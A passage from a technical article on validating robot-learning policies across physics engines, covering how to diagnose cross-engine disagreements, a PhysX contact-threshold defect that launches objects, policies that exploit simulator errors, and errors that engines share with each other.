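Here $\Delta_i$ is the engine's largest error in predicting a single step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $L_V$ is the most that expected future reward can change per unit of distance between states. The limit is often loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction equals 99, and $L_V$ may be very large for a walking robot, since moving a foot by a millimetre can make it catch on a step.

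Next, the proof defines a blended rule $T_Q$, which picks engine $i$ with probability $w_i$ at every step. Assuming that the best blend has a smaller worst-case error than any single engine, the proof concludes that the blend's gap is at most the smallest $G_i$.

This cannot be true of every blend. If one engine were perfect, its gap would be zero, and blending it equally with two imperfect engines could only widen that gap. The proof avoids such cases through its assumption and because it uses the weights that bring the blend closest to reality. A team cannot choose those weights without knowing reality's transition rule.

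The assumption is also harder to meet than it sounds, because opposite errors need not cancel when a blend picks an engine at random. *PolySim* suggests that they do by picturing the engines as points on a map with reality somewhere between them. Suppose a foot really lands at 0 mm, engine A puts it at +2 mm and engine B puts it at −2 mm. The average of the two predictions is exactly right, but the blend puts the foot at either +2 or −2 mm, so it is 2 mm wrong every time. The proof measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one set of predicted outcomes must move to match another, and this distance is also 2 mm for the blend.

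When reality has one definite outcome, a blend of two engines can have a smaller worst-case error than either engine only if they go wrong in different situations. If engine A is 4 mm wrong when a foot slides and exact when it sticks, and engine B is the reverse, an equal blend is on average 2 mm wrong in both situations, which is half the worst-case error of either engine. Engines with different contact laws could plausibly go wrong in different situations, but the paper has no measurements showing whether the three simulators it used do.

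Even if the assumption holds, a smaller upper bound on the gap does not guarantee a smaller gap. An engine with an upper bound of 10 might have a gap of 1, while a blend with an upper bound of 8 might have a gap of 5. To address this, the proof relies on the claim that the gap of the engine with the smallest one-step error comes arbitrarily close to its upper bound, which is presented as standard but not derived. The proof also does not rule out that another engine, with a larger one-step error, has the smallest gap.

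Finally, the theorem concerns a different kind of training from the one in the experiments. The blend can switch engines at every step, whereas in joint training each simulated robot stays in one engine. Suppose an exploit needs ten consecutive steps in engine A. In an equal blend of two engines, the chance that ten given steps all fall in A is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%, so the exploit almost never works. In joint training, half the robots are always in A, and the exploit can work for all of them. A policy that receives past observations could also learn to identify its engine from how the robot responds, and then use a different exploit in each one. Such a policy would score well in every training engine, and only a test in a held-out engine would be likely to expose it.

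## Finding the cause of a disagreement

A policy may score lower in a second engine because that engine's copy of the robot contains a mistake, or because one of the engines computed an impossible motion, rather than because of a flaw in the policy. There are five main possible causes.

A *translation mistake* is an error in copying the robot, the task or the policy's software. *PhySA* describes one in its reward code, which gave a bonus while the humanoid's torso was at least 1.1 metres above the floor. The Unitree G1's torso is 0.79 metres above the floor when it stands, so the robot never received the bonus until the researchers lowered the threshold.

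Two correct copies can still differ in their parameter values, as in the armature mismatch described earlier. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) adjusted engine parameters to match real data and found that friction and maximum motor speed have a large effect on transfer.

Either engine can have a *defect*, meaning a programming error or an approximation that becomes inaccurate in some situation. A defect can make a good policy fail. In an *engine-specific exploit*, the policy instead earns reward from an error in its favour.

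The policy may also be *fragile*, meaning that almost any small change makes it fail. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes modern learning methods as brittle, or sensitive to shifts in their inputs. A fragile policy would probably fail in any second engine, even an accurate one.

### Why sound runs drift apart

Testers often start by plotting the two runs on one graph, where some gap between the curves is normal. For example, if a foot comes down at 1 metre per second and engine B's stiffer contacts make the floor effectively 1 mm higher, the foot lands a millisecond earlier in B, perhaps in an earlier physics step. At its next decision, the policy receives slightly different readings and sends a slightly different command, which affects every later step.

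How far the runs separate depends on what the policy can sense and correct. An upright body tips over like an upside-down pendulum, and without correction a small lean $x_0$ grows roughly as

$$x(t) = x_0\, e^{t\sqrt{g/\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the height of the centre of mass. At 0.9 metres, a lean of 1 mm becomes 27 mm after one second. A sound policy senses the lean and removes it. But many walking policies can't sense where they are in the room, so errors in position accumulate. At two strides a second, a difference of 1 cm per stride adds up to half a metre in 25 seconds, about as much as the ANYmal-C's positions differed between Isaac Lab and MuJoCo in the student report.

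*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* shows both effects in the ANYmal D, another four-legged robot. Its author built a MuJoCo model of the robot and replayed joint commands recorded in Isaac Lab. The MuJoCo robot stayed fairly close to the recording for the first half second. After two seconds, it matched the recording less closely than if it had stayed frozen in its starting state. But when a policy already known to walk controlled the same MuJoCo robot and could react to what happened, the robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

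Two runs of the same simulation can diverge even within one engine. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) restarted simulations from states saved while objects were touching. In SAPIEN, which uses PhysX, the restarted motion differed from the original by millimetres to centimetres. PhysX keeps information about earlier contacts that a saved state does not restore.

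They also ran one policy twice in the same engine, from the same 675 starting scenes, and 46 of the outcomes (about 7%) changed. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, and the second set of runs used a slightly newer version of the benchmark. So if 7% of episodes end differently in two engines, the engines may not be the cause.

### Changing one thing at a time

Switching engines changes many details at once, so most of the diagnosis should happen within one engine. The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort.

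1. Run the policy again in A with new random seeds. This gives the normal variation in its score, and a drop in B that is no larger needs no further explanation.

2. Repeat the parity checks, then run a controller in B that already works on the real robot. If that controller also fails, the copy of the robot or engine B is a more likely cause than the policy.

3. Keep the policy in A and give A one of B's values at a time, such as the time step, the friction coefficient or the torque limit. If one change reproduces the drop, the parameter values are probably the cause.

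4. Make small changes in A that have nothing to do with B, such as 5% more mass, a few milliseconds of delay or a light push. A policy that fails under many of these is fragile.

5. Replay the recorded commands in the engine that produced them, and look for the first physics step at which something impossible happens. An object may speed up with nothing pushing it, for example, or the contact solver may apply a force between bodies that are not touching.

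6. Correct only the suspected error and run the episode again in the same engine. If the score rises, the error was hurting the policy. If it falls, and the policy had survived the small changes in step 4, the policy was probably exploiting the error.

The last two steps work in either engine. Step 6 should first replay the commands, since a policy that can react may avoid the fault by chance. It should then do new runs with the policy in control, because commands chosen for the faulty physics may not suit the corrected physics.

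Changing one setting at a time can mislead a tester when two settings cause a fault together. In the earlier example of a damped joint that shook harder at every step, either adding armature or shortening the time step from 5 milliseconds to 1 stops the shaking. The shorter time step changes the factor from −1.5 to 0.5. A tester who tried only one of these changes would attribute the whole fault to that setting.

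### A false contact in PhysX

Zhou and colleagues used exact replay to find a defect that made good policies fail in RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot that runs in SAPIEN with PhysX 5.3.1. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. The can was drifting at 0.2 metres per second. One 4-millisecond physics step later, it was moving at 22 metres per second, and it flew out of the basket. The robot was not touching the can, but the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy.

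The can weighs 10 grams, so it had gained 2.4 joules, about as much energy as it would gain by falling 25 metres.

Ordinary video doesn't show the cause of such an event, because the launch happens between two frames. Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step and flags objects that speed up on contact more than gravity or the robot could cause. Five robotics engineers reviewed 40 flagged clips from the can task and judged 37 of them physically implausible. The tool was less reliable on two other benchmarks, where fewer than a third of the flags were correct, so people had to check them.

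#### Exact replay

Because PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and replays the recorded motor commands from the first step. It also restores values that the engine does not store. For example, RoboTwin's success check reads the gripper opening that the policy last commanded. When the researchers left that value out, only 7 of 12 failures in a bowl-stacking task had the same outcome on replay, compared with all 12 when they included it. In a larger check, all 96 failed episodes matched their recordings to the last digit.

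Zhou and colleagues could then repeat an episode and change one setting 0.1 seconds before the can shot out. They tried this on 21 failures and 16 successes in which the can had been ejected:

| Change | Failures that became successes | Median top speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Limit separation speed to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Make the can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| Use more solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

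Counting only successes would have been misleading. Increasing the number of solver iterations turned over half of the failures into successes, but the can still typically reached a speed that no real can would reach in a basket. When the researchers applied the changes from the start of the episode, each one also fixed failures that had involved no ejection, because an early change alters everything that follows, including outcomes unrelated to the fault.

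#### The threshold

At the moment of ejection, PhysX typically computed an overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket. The can had moved less than 1 mm in that step, so it could not have entered the wall that far. In the episodes the researchers traced, the two pieces were typically 15 mm apart when the step began.

PhysX finds the distance between two shapes with GJK, an algorithm named after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi. GJK narrows the search through a series of points, line segments and triangles. Very thin triangles can cause numerical trouble, so PhysX 5.3.1 discards any triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ that satisfies

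$$\|ab \times ac\|^2 \le 2^{-23}$$

with lengths in metres. For a right triangle with two equal sides of length $L$, the left side is $L^4$, so PhysX discards the triangle if $L$ is below about 1.9 cm. That is not small for a basket. The piece of wall in the can episode measured 12 by 20 by 15 mm.

After discarding a triangle that it needed, the algorithm can stop before it has found the closest points. The next part of the code may then use the far side of the wall, and count the gap plus the wall's thickness as an overlap. PhysX removes the whole overlap in one step. For an overlap of 21.5 mm and a step of 4 milliseconds, that takes a speed of

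$$\frac{0.0215}{0.004} \approx 5.4 \text{ metres per second}$$

The measured change in the can's velocity was 4.4 metres per second.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to $2^{-46}$, which reduces the critical length to about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on 20 false contacts and 4 real ones. The code produced all 24 with the old threshold, but only the 4 real ones, at the correct depth, with the new one. This test is stronger evidence than the rescued episodes because it reproduces the error and removes it by changing one constant.

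#### The same can in three engines

A separate stress test compared how PhysX and MuJoCo push apart overlapping bodies. The researchers placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, with no robot in the scene, and gave both engines the same shapes, masses and time step.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown out of place | Median exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
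| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, shorter time constant | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

In a simpler test with the can pushed 20 mm into the basket floor, the can shot out at 4.20 metres per second in PhysX, 1.05 in MuJoCo and 1.02 in Bullet. Raising Bullet's error reduction parameter to 0.8 increased the can's speed in that engine to 10.22 metres per second. The ejection speed therefore depends as much on settings as on the choice of engine.

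The stress test could not have found the false contact, because it began with real overlaps. When the researchers placed the can in the position recorded just before the ejection, it did not overlap the basket and moved away at only 0.23 metres per second. The error in that episode depended on data that GJK had stored five steps earlier. Comparing engines in a simple, isolated scene can miss a defect that depends on earlier steps.

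#### Scores after the repair

Zhou and colleagues changed the threshold in a copy of the simulator and reran two policies on the five tasks where ejections were common. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 before the change, and its episodes with an impossible ejection fell from 12 to none. HyVLA's successes rose from 90 to 94. After 200 more runs in each version, HyVLA had succeeded in 269 of 300 episodes in the original simulator and 290 of 300 in the changed one, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

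The repair's effect on LingBot-VA is much clearer from the disappearance of the ejections than from the success counts. In the 83 starting scenes shared by both versions, LingBot-VA succeeded in eight only after the repair and in two only before it. If the repair had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in nine such comparisons. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference, with 719 successes in 780 episodes compared with 721.

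RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations also support the conclusion that the engine was making sound behaviour fail. The script uses the exact position of every object, yet it failed on 22 starting scenes in the can task, and 16 of those failures involved an ejection. Limiting the separation speed turned 13 of them into successes. RoboTwin skips any scene where the script fails, so the defect also affected which scenes the policies were tested on.

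The repair changed the ranking of five models:

| Model | Original engine, of 100 | Repaired engine, of 100 | Real robot, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

HyVLA ranked first in the original engine and fourth in the repaired one, and it was also fourth on the real robot. After the repair, the rank correlation with the real results rose from 0.40 to 0.97, where 1 means the order is identical. But most of the gaps between models are tiny. If HyVLA's score after the repair is its success rate over all 300 runs, 96.7%, it moves ahead of LingBot-VLA and the correlation falls to 0.87. The robot tests also used three tasks instead of five, and models with extra training on real demonstrations. The repair probably improved the ranking, but five models are too few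 to tell by how much.

### A longer time step in MuJoCo

*PhySA* investigated a disagreement about smoothness. Its reward for smooth humanoid walking seemed to work in MuJoCo but made no clear difference in Isaac Lab. The samples were very small, and the original improvement came from a single training run:

| Experiment | Training runs | Change in joint acceleration | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
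| MuJoCo, original | 1 | −59.5% | – |
| MuJoCo, repeated | 3 | −7.2% | 0.45 |
| Isaac Lab | 3 | −2.2% | 0.71 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness reward × 50 | 5 | −1.0% | 0.91 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness reward × 60 | 5 | −1.1% | 0.87 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the reward had no effect. None of the repeated experiments, including the one in MuJoCo, showed a clear improvement. The original improvement may therefore not have been real, and this should be checked before looking for reasons it disappeared in the second engine.

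The researchers then changed the time step without changing the engine. MuJoCo normally divided each 15-millisecond control interval in this task into five steps of 3 milliseconds. When they trained three new policies with a physics step of 1/60 second (16.7 milliseconds), joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. They attribute the increase to spikes in force when a foot lands, which shorter steps average out.

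This kind of test can separate the effect of the time step from that of the engine, and the result shows that a measure of smoothness can depend heavily on the time step. Two engines running at different time steps could give very different joint accelerations even if they used the same contact law.

The time step explains less of the missing improvement. If a longer step made both the new policy and the baseline five times rougher, the percentage difference between them would stay the same. *PhySA* argues that the step changes how much the smoothness term counts relative to the rest of the reward, but multiplying that term by 50 or 60 in Isaac Lab, to restore its normal size, did not bring the improvement back.

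The rerun also trained new policies, so rougher physics and a rougher gait could both have contributed to the rise. Running one frozen policy at both time steps would separate their effects. Training in Isaac Lab at MuJoCo's time step, as *PhySA* proposes, would also be useful.

### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

The audit of the ANYmal D is the clearest recent case of policies that succeed because of a simulator's errors, but it compares MuJoCo with a neural network. The network predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands, then uses its own predictions as input.

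Policies trained in several such networks almost never fell in the networks' predictions but always fell in MuJoCo. In a pilot, three of them had predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, higher than the 2.07 predicted for a policy that could walk. That policy, trained in the network released by the system's original developers, fell in 10% of MuJoCo episodes. Some of the difference may come from a penalty for uncertain predictions, which the released network supported and the other three lacked.

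The failed policies had also moved far outside the recorded data. Their predicted states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' own policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released network. This would be expected if the failed policies were exploiting the network's errors, since training rewards a policy for finding places where those errors are favourable.

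Before training any policies, the author decided to test the MuJoCo model by checking that the developers' policy could walk in it. That policy fell once in 80 episodes, so a gross translation mistake is unlikely. The author chose the model's friction and other constants from recordings before seeing how the new policies performed, so the choice could not have favoured one result.

Running a trusted policy in the suspect simulator can also show whether the simulator is at fault. The author trained a larger network to imitate MuJoCo, using 6 million steps of MuJoCo data, and ran the developers' policy in it. The policy fell in 15.5% of the predicted episodes and followed its commands only 31% as well as in MuJoCo. Since the same policy walks in MuJoCo, the network was at fault.

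A network's short-range accuracy did not show whether it would produce a working policy. Eighteen copies of the released network, adjusted with MuJoCo data, all predicted one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Running the trusted policy inside each copy ranked the copies much better than short-range accuracy did. That ranking may partly reflect how much the adjustment had changed each copy, and the method requires a policy that already works.

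Fragility could still explain part of the failure in MuJoCo. The new policies had little training, and even the best of them fell much more often than the developers' policy. The direct test for an exploit would be to correct an error in a network and check whether the predicted score falls, but the audit did not do this. It also did not use a physical robot. Its results are good evidence that policies exploit learned simulators, but they don't show how often policies exploit conventional engines.

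### Few documented exploits between conventional engines

There are few good examples of researchers exposing a reward exploit by swapping one conventional physics engine for another. The closest published accounts each lack part of the evidence.

The hide-and-seek agents in *AI Finds A Way* exploited their MuJoCo simulation in two ways. The hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use them. This relied on how MuJoCo computes contacts, and a second engine might have blocked it. The seekers could surf on boxes because the environment let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not on the ground, so a faithful copy of the rules in another engine would probably have allowed surfing too. The account describes no test in a second engine.

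Boeing describes an exploit that depends more directly on the engine. In evolved two-legged robots, a foot sometimes sinks deep into the ground, and the engine's correction throws the robot forwards or upwards. The genetic algorithm selects these gaits because they travel further. Boeing expected that a single gait would be very unlikely to benefit from this in every engine, since each engine corrects overlaps differently. The earlier physical trials are consistent with that, because gaits evolved in several engines worked more often, but they do not prove that deep foot contact caused the other gaits to fail.

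In both the can and the evolved-robot cases, the engine removes an overlap too quickly. This error made $e_A$ negative for LingBot-VA, which succeeded less often as a result, and positive for the robots that gained speed. A team that sees only the scores in two engines can't tell these cases apart, because either can produce a large gap.

Untraced exploits may explain some of the large drops in published train-test matrices. They could be why the success rate of humanoid policies in *PolySim* fell from 96% to 4%, but differences in motor settings could also explain that drop. To demonstrate an exploit, researchers would have to identify the error in the physics engine, then show that the policy earns reward from it and loses that reward when the error is corrected. Many teams have little reason to do this work, because when a policy fails in the second engine, it is quicker to add domain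 randomization and train again.

### Deciding which engine is wrong

If a can stays in the basket in MuJoCo and flies out in PhysX, the correct result cannot be determined from the scores alone or from an engine's reputation. In one MuJoCo episode that Zhou and colleagues examined, the engine computed a contact 243 mm deep between a mug and a microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug shot out of the gripper and the policy failed.

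A third engine provides another result to compare but can't resolve the disagreement. At its default setting, Bullet behaved like MuJoCo in the can test, but changing one parameter made it throw the can even faster than PhysX did.

Conservation laws are a better test because they hold whatever the correct motion is. If a robot moves on a fixed floor and nothing else pushes it, its total energy $E$, including the energy in any springs, cannot rise by more than the work its motors do:

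$$E(t_2) - E(t_1) \;\le\; \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \tau \cdot \dot{q}\; dt$$

Contact and friction with the floor can only remove energy. A repeated surplus, such as the extra 3 watts of the imaginary stamping biped, therefore points to an error in the engine. Small surpluses can come from the integrator, so testers should first measure the surplus in a simple motion such as free fall. An engine can show no surplus and still be wrong, for example by making friction too strong.

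Zhou and colleagues applied a similar idea to 13 scenes without a robot by checking whether any body moved much faster than free fall could explain. PhysX failed in one scene, where a heavy cube landed on a light one and the light cube flew off at 63 metres per second. This speed limit is only approximate, because a heavy body can pass some of its energy to a light one. But no body exceeded about 3 metres per second in MuJoCo or in Rigid IPC, a research simulator that guarantees that bodies never overlap at the end of a step. Lowering the GJK threshold did not help here, because the cubes really did overlap.

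A time step that is too long can also cause a disagreement. To check for this, the tester runs the same short motion at steps of $h$, $h/2$ and $h/4$. For semi-implicit Euler, each halving should roughly halve the remaining error. In half a second of free fall, for example, shortening the step from 4 to 2 milliseconds changes the distance by 4.9 mm, and shortening it again to 1 millisecond changes it by 2.45 mm. If engine A's result moves towards engine B's as the step shrinks, A's step was probably too long.

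Shortening the time step works best for a single impact or a few steps, since a long walking run may never converge on one trajectory. It reveals only errors that depend on the time step, so it won't expose a friction pyramid that is always 41% too strong along the diagonal. It can also make a false contact worse. If PhysX removed the can's 21.5 mm overlap in 1 millisecond instead of 4, the can would leave at about 21 metres per second, unless a limit on the separation speed prevented it.

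Only real data can show whether an engine's laws and parameter values match the world, but the experiment can be much simpler than a full robot run. A real can placed gently in a basket stays there, which is enough to show that a simulation that ejects it is wrong. For friction, a block sliding down a measured slope is easier to interpret than a walking robot, whose motor and sensor errors also affect the result.

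The engine that best matches real data may vary with the situation. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* found this even after tuning. Tuning can also hide a faulty physical law. For example, a tester can adjust the friction coefficient until an engine with a friction pyramid matches a block sliding along one axis, but the engine will still be wrong along the diagonal. Testers should therefore keep some measurements out of the tuning and use them to check the engine afterwards.

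## Why two engines can agree and both be wrong

Two engines can agree and both be wrong because of a *shared approximation*, which is a simplification of physics, or an error in the model, that is present in both engines, so comparing them cannot reveal it. A team usually looks for the cause when two engines disagree, but is likely to move on to testing on the robot when they agree.

Engine A gives a policy a score of $J_R + e_A$ and engine B gives it $J_R + e_B$, where $J_R$ is again the score on the real robot. Each error has a part $s$ that the engines have in common and a part peculiar to one of them:

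$$e_A = s + a, \qquad e_B = s + b$$

Suppose engine A overstates a policy's real-world score by $s + a$ and engine B overstates it by $s + b$, where $s$ is the error they share. The difference between the two scores is $a - b$, because $s$ cancels however large it is. Training in A rewards a high $s$ as much as a high $a$, so a policy can learn to exploit the shared error and keep that advantage in B.

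Two engines can have four layers in common:

| Layer | Example of an error in both engines | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | A foot on a single contact point twists without resistance | Measurements of real contacts |
| Code | Two simulators built on one version of PhysX compute the same false contact | An engine with different contact code |
| Inputs | The robot file makes a leg 10% too light | Weighing the leg |
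| Task | The success check counts an object that the gripper is still holding | Watching the episodes |

### Rigid bodies, point contacts and constant friction

Most robotics engines treat a robot as a set of rigid bodies that touch at points, with a constant friction coefficient. Le Lidec and colleagues call the underlying laws hypothetical, though experiments have generally supported them. But a real rubber sole flattens under load, its grip changes with speed and dust, and a slender leg bends. A gait that works only if the leg doesn't bend can pass in every engine that models legs as rigid.

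Twisting is a clear example because the missing force is easy to calculate. A round contact patch of radius $R$, pressed evenly against the floor with force $N$, can resist twisting with a torque of up to

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,\mu N R$$

Friction on a contact patch 2 cm in radius that carries 300 newtons, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, can resist a twisting torque of up to 2 newton-metres. A single-point contact has no radius, so it offers no resistance to twisting. MuJoCo can add torsional friction to a contact, but the user has to switch it on.

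### Different names for the same solver

Simulators often share an engine. *ComFree-Sim*, a 2026 paper on a new GPU engine, notes that robot-learning platforms typically build on existing engines and focus on tasks, robot models and rendering. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) brings together many robot benchmarks, a dozen of which run on PhysX through Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab or SAPIEN. A policy that succeeds on several of these PhysX benchmarks has been shown to work on several tasks but in only one engine. The PhysX collision threshold that launched the can from its basket could affect any simulator built on the same version.

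The MuJoCo family has spread in a similar way:

| Software | Relation to MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| MJX, JAX version | Same algorithms, rewritten, with different collision code for convex meshes |
| MuJoCo Warp | Rewritten for NVIDIA hardware, without the Gauss-Seidel solver or the pass that reduces slip |
| MJX, Warp version | Runs MuJoCo Warp |
| Newton with its MuJoCo solver | Runs MuJoCo or MuJoCo Warp, by default with MuJoCo's collision detection |
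| Newton with Kamino | A separate solver for hard contacts |
| Newton with XPBD, VBD or Featherstone | Separate solvers |

A test within this family still has some value. MuJoCo's documentation advises users of MJX's JAX version to cut the number of solver iterations to the lowest that keeps the simulation stable. A policy trained that way may depend on errors from stopping the solver early, and running it in ordinary MuJoCo with more iterations could reveal this. Contact points can also differ. Where a mesh rests on a plane, MuJoCo Warp creates up to four and the original MuJoCo up to three. But all these versions use the same contact law, so a gait that gains lift from skidding under MuJoCo's convex relaxation will probably gain it in each of them.

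Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend* page describes MuJoCo Warp as Newton's primary, validated solver, with Kamino in beta on selected tasks. It also reports that policies transferred successfully between PhysX and Newton in both directions. If those policies ran on MuJoCo Warp, the transfers were between two contact families.

Engines with different solvers can still share collision code. In their 2023 survey of open-source tools, Le Lidec and colleagues listed MuJoCo, Drake, Bullet and ODE as users of the same collision library, libccd. A fault in libccd could give all four engines the same wrong contact point, and even a perfect contact solver would then compute the wrong force.

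### The same robot file and the same reward

Parity checks confirm that both engines simulate the same robot. They are necessary for a fair comparison, but they also guarantee that any mistake in the robot file is present in both engines. If the file makes a leg 10% too light, a policy that swings the leg quickly has an easier task in both.

Motor models have the same problem. Many simulations limit a motor's torque to a constant, whatever its speed. In the simplest model of an electric motor, the available torque instead falls steadily as the motor speeds up:

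$$\tau_{\max}(\omega) = \tau_0\left(1 - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right)$$

where $\tau_0$ is the torque at standstill and $\omega_0$ is the speed at which none is left. A motor with 40 newton-metres at standstill has 20 at half of its top speed. A jump that needs 30 at that point would succeed in both engines and fail on the robot. *Embodied First Exam* avoids this by modelling its actuators on the manufacturers' measured torque-speed curves, rotor inertia and friction.

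Simplified collision shapes can create surfaces that don't exist. Abuelsamen gives the example of a hollow object inside a single convex hull, which fills the hollow, so a fingertip stops in what looks like empty space. With a mug, the hull would close off both the opening and the handle, and a policy could learn to lift the mug by pressing on the invisible surface. The policy would also pass in a second engine that used the same hull.

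A fault in the task doesn't depend on the physics. The humanoid in *PhySA* could not have earned the height bonus in any engine. The observations are also part of the task. If both simulations give the policy an object's exact position, neither tests whether the policy can handle a camera that is off by a centimetre.

### Cube tosses and robot jumps

Measuring the errors that engines share requires recordings of real motion. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2022) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet against recordings of 550 tosses of an acrylic cube, 10 cm wide and weighing 0.37 kg, onto a wooden table. Drake then used an older solver than the convex one described earlier, so each of the three engines computed contact differently.

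Each simulation began from the cube's recorded position and velocity. For each engine, an optimiser searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that gave the smallest average error over the tosses. The stiffness and damping rows below use each engine's own units, so they cannot be compared across columns.

| | Drake | MuJoCo | Bullet | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
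| Stiffness | 10,800 | 3,300 | 1,800 | – |
| Damping | 0.4 | 45 | 27 | – |
| Position error, share of cube width | 13.5% | 25.1% | 14.9% | – |
| Rotation error | 16.5° | 21.7° | 16.5° | – |

The position errors are between 1.4 and 2.5 cm, which is good for a tumbling cube. Fitting and scoring used the same 550 tosses, but fitting only three parameters to that many tosses leaves little room for overfitting.

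Drake and Bullet were almost equally accurate, but Drake's best friction coefficient was about half the measured value and Bullet's was twice the measured value. The results were sensitive to friction, so this difference is unlikely to be noise in the fit. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each contact model may need its own value to make up for effects it leaves out. Engines matched in this way may agree only on the motion used to match them. For example, a cube on a 15-degree slope needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.27 to stay still. It would slide in Drake and in reality, but stay still in Bullet.

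Drake and Bullet also both made the cube bounce too little. The real cube left the table at about an eighth of its impact speed, and the simulated cubes rebounded less than that. Usually this mattered little, but sometimes the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. These cases explain why the standard deviation of the rotation error was about 20 degrees. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its impacts were too soft and it sank further into the table.

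All three engines predicted several of the same tosses badly. Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly separated these tosses from the rest, though many involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction. This is direct evidence that engines with different contact models can fail on the same motions, but it doesn't show how strongly their errors are correlated. That would require comparing the errors toss by toss.

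The second data set contained 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Bullet could not be included because it had no built-in way to model armature. The researchers started each simulation just before landing, applied the motor torques recorded on the robot, and compared 50 milliseconds of motion. The error is a weighted sum over positions and velocities.

| | Drake | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 38.0 | 30.0 |
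| Stiffness | 9,400 | 1,600 |
| Damping | 3.0 | 270 |
| Friction coefficient | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Both engines reproduced the vertical speed of the pelvis well, and many parameter values gave similar results. Their close agreement on friction is weak evidence that the value is right, because the feet hardly slipped and other coefficients would have worked about as well.

When Cassie landed on the rear of its feet, both Drake and MuJoCo had large errors at every parameter setting. The simulated robots twisted much more about the points of contact than the real robot, which twisted only slightly. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the real feet met the ground in patches of contact that resisted twisting, which neither simulation represented. A policy that avoided heel landings because of the simulated twist would be too cautious, and one that used the twist to turn quickly would fail on the robot.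 Comparing the two engines would reveal neither problem.

The jumps also contained errors in the inputs, because the real Cassie differed substantially from its models. The researchers did not identify the differences, which may have been in spring stiffness and joint damping. They chose the 50-millisecond window partly to limit the effect of these differences, so the results support the engines' treatment of a landing but not of a long walk.

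### Later comparisons with real motion

The cube tosses have become a common data set. For example, *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) used them to identify parameters in a simulator based on MuJoCo. More recent work covers a wider range of motions.

*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton with motion-capture recordings of 14 kinds of experiment, including sliding blocks, bouncing balls and cloth. For rigid bodies, Isaac Sim used PhysX and Newton used its MuJoCo solver. The researchers measured properties such as friction and bounciness separately, entered them in each engine and left the other settings at their defaults. No engine was accurate in every experiment, and sudden impacts caused some of the largest errors.

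One of the experiments, Newton's cradle (the row of hanging metal balls), illustrates how two engines could agree on a wrong answer. In a good cradle, the ball that swings out carries nearly all the momentum of the ball that swung in. If two engines from different contact families both gave the balls no bounce, the balls in a cradle of five would move off together, and the last one would carry only 20% of the momentum. The engines would agree, and only a comparison with a real cradle would expose the error.

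In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) replayed five recorded robot-object interactions in MuJoCo, Newton with MuJoCo Warp, and PhysX. They classed the first two as one contact family. PhysX reproduced three of the recorded tasks after they adapted its contact and damping settings, though the improvement varied from case to case. They report separately how closely the engines match the recording and how closely they match one another. This is useful because two engines can agree closely and both be far from the recording.

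### How much a second pass is worth

The effect of shared errors on a pass can be calculated for invented numbers. Suppose that a bad policy, meaning one that would fail on the robot, has a 20% chance of passing in each engine. If passes in A and B are independent, it passes both 4% of the time. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two outcomes and a pass rate of $p$ in each engine, the chance becomes

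$$P(\text{passes both}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

A correlation of 0.5 raises the probability that a bad policy passes both engines to $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$, three times the 0.04 expected under independence. Dividing by $p = 0.2$ gives the probability that a bad policy that has passed A will also pass B, which is 20% under independence and 60% with a correlation of 0.5.

That conditional chance is what matters in practice, because training has already made the policy good at A. Suppose the team thinks, after the pass in A, that the policy is as likely to be good as bad, and that a good policy passes B 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass in B raises the chance that the policy is good to

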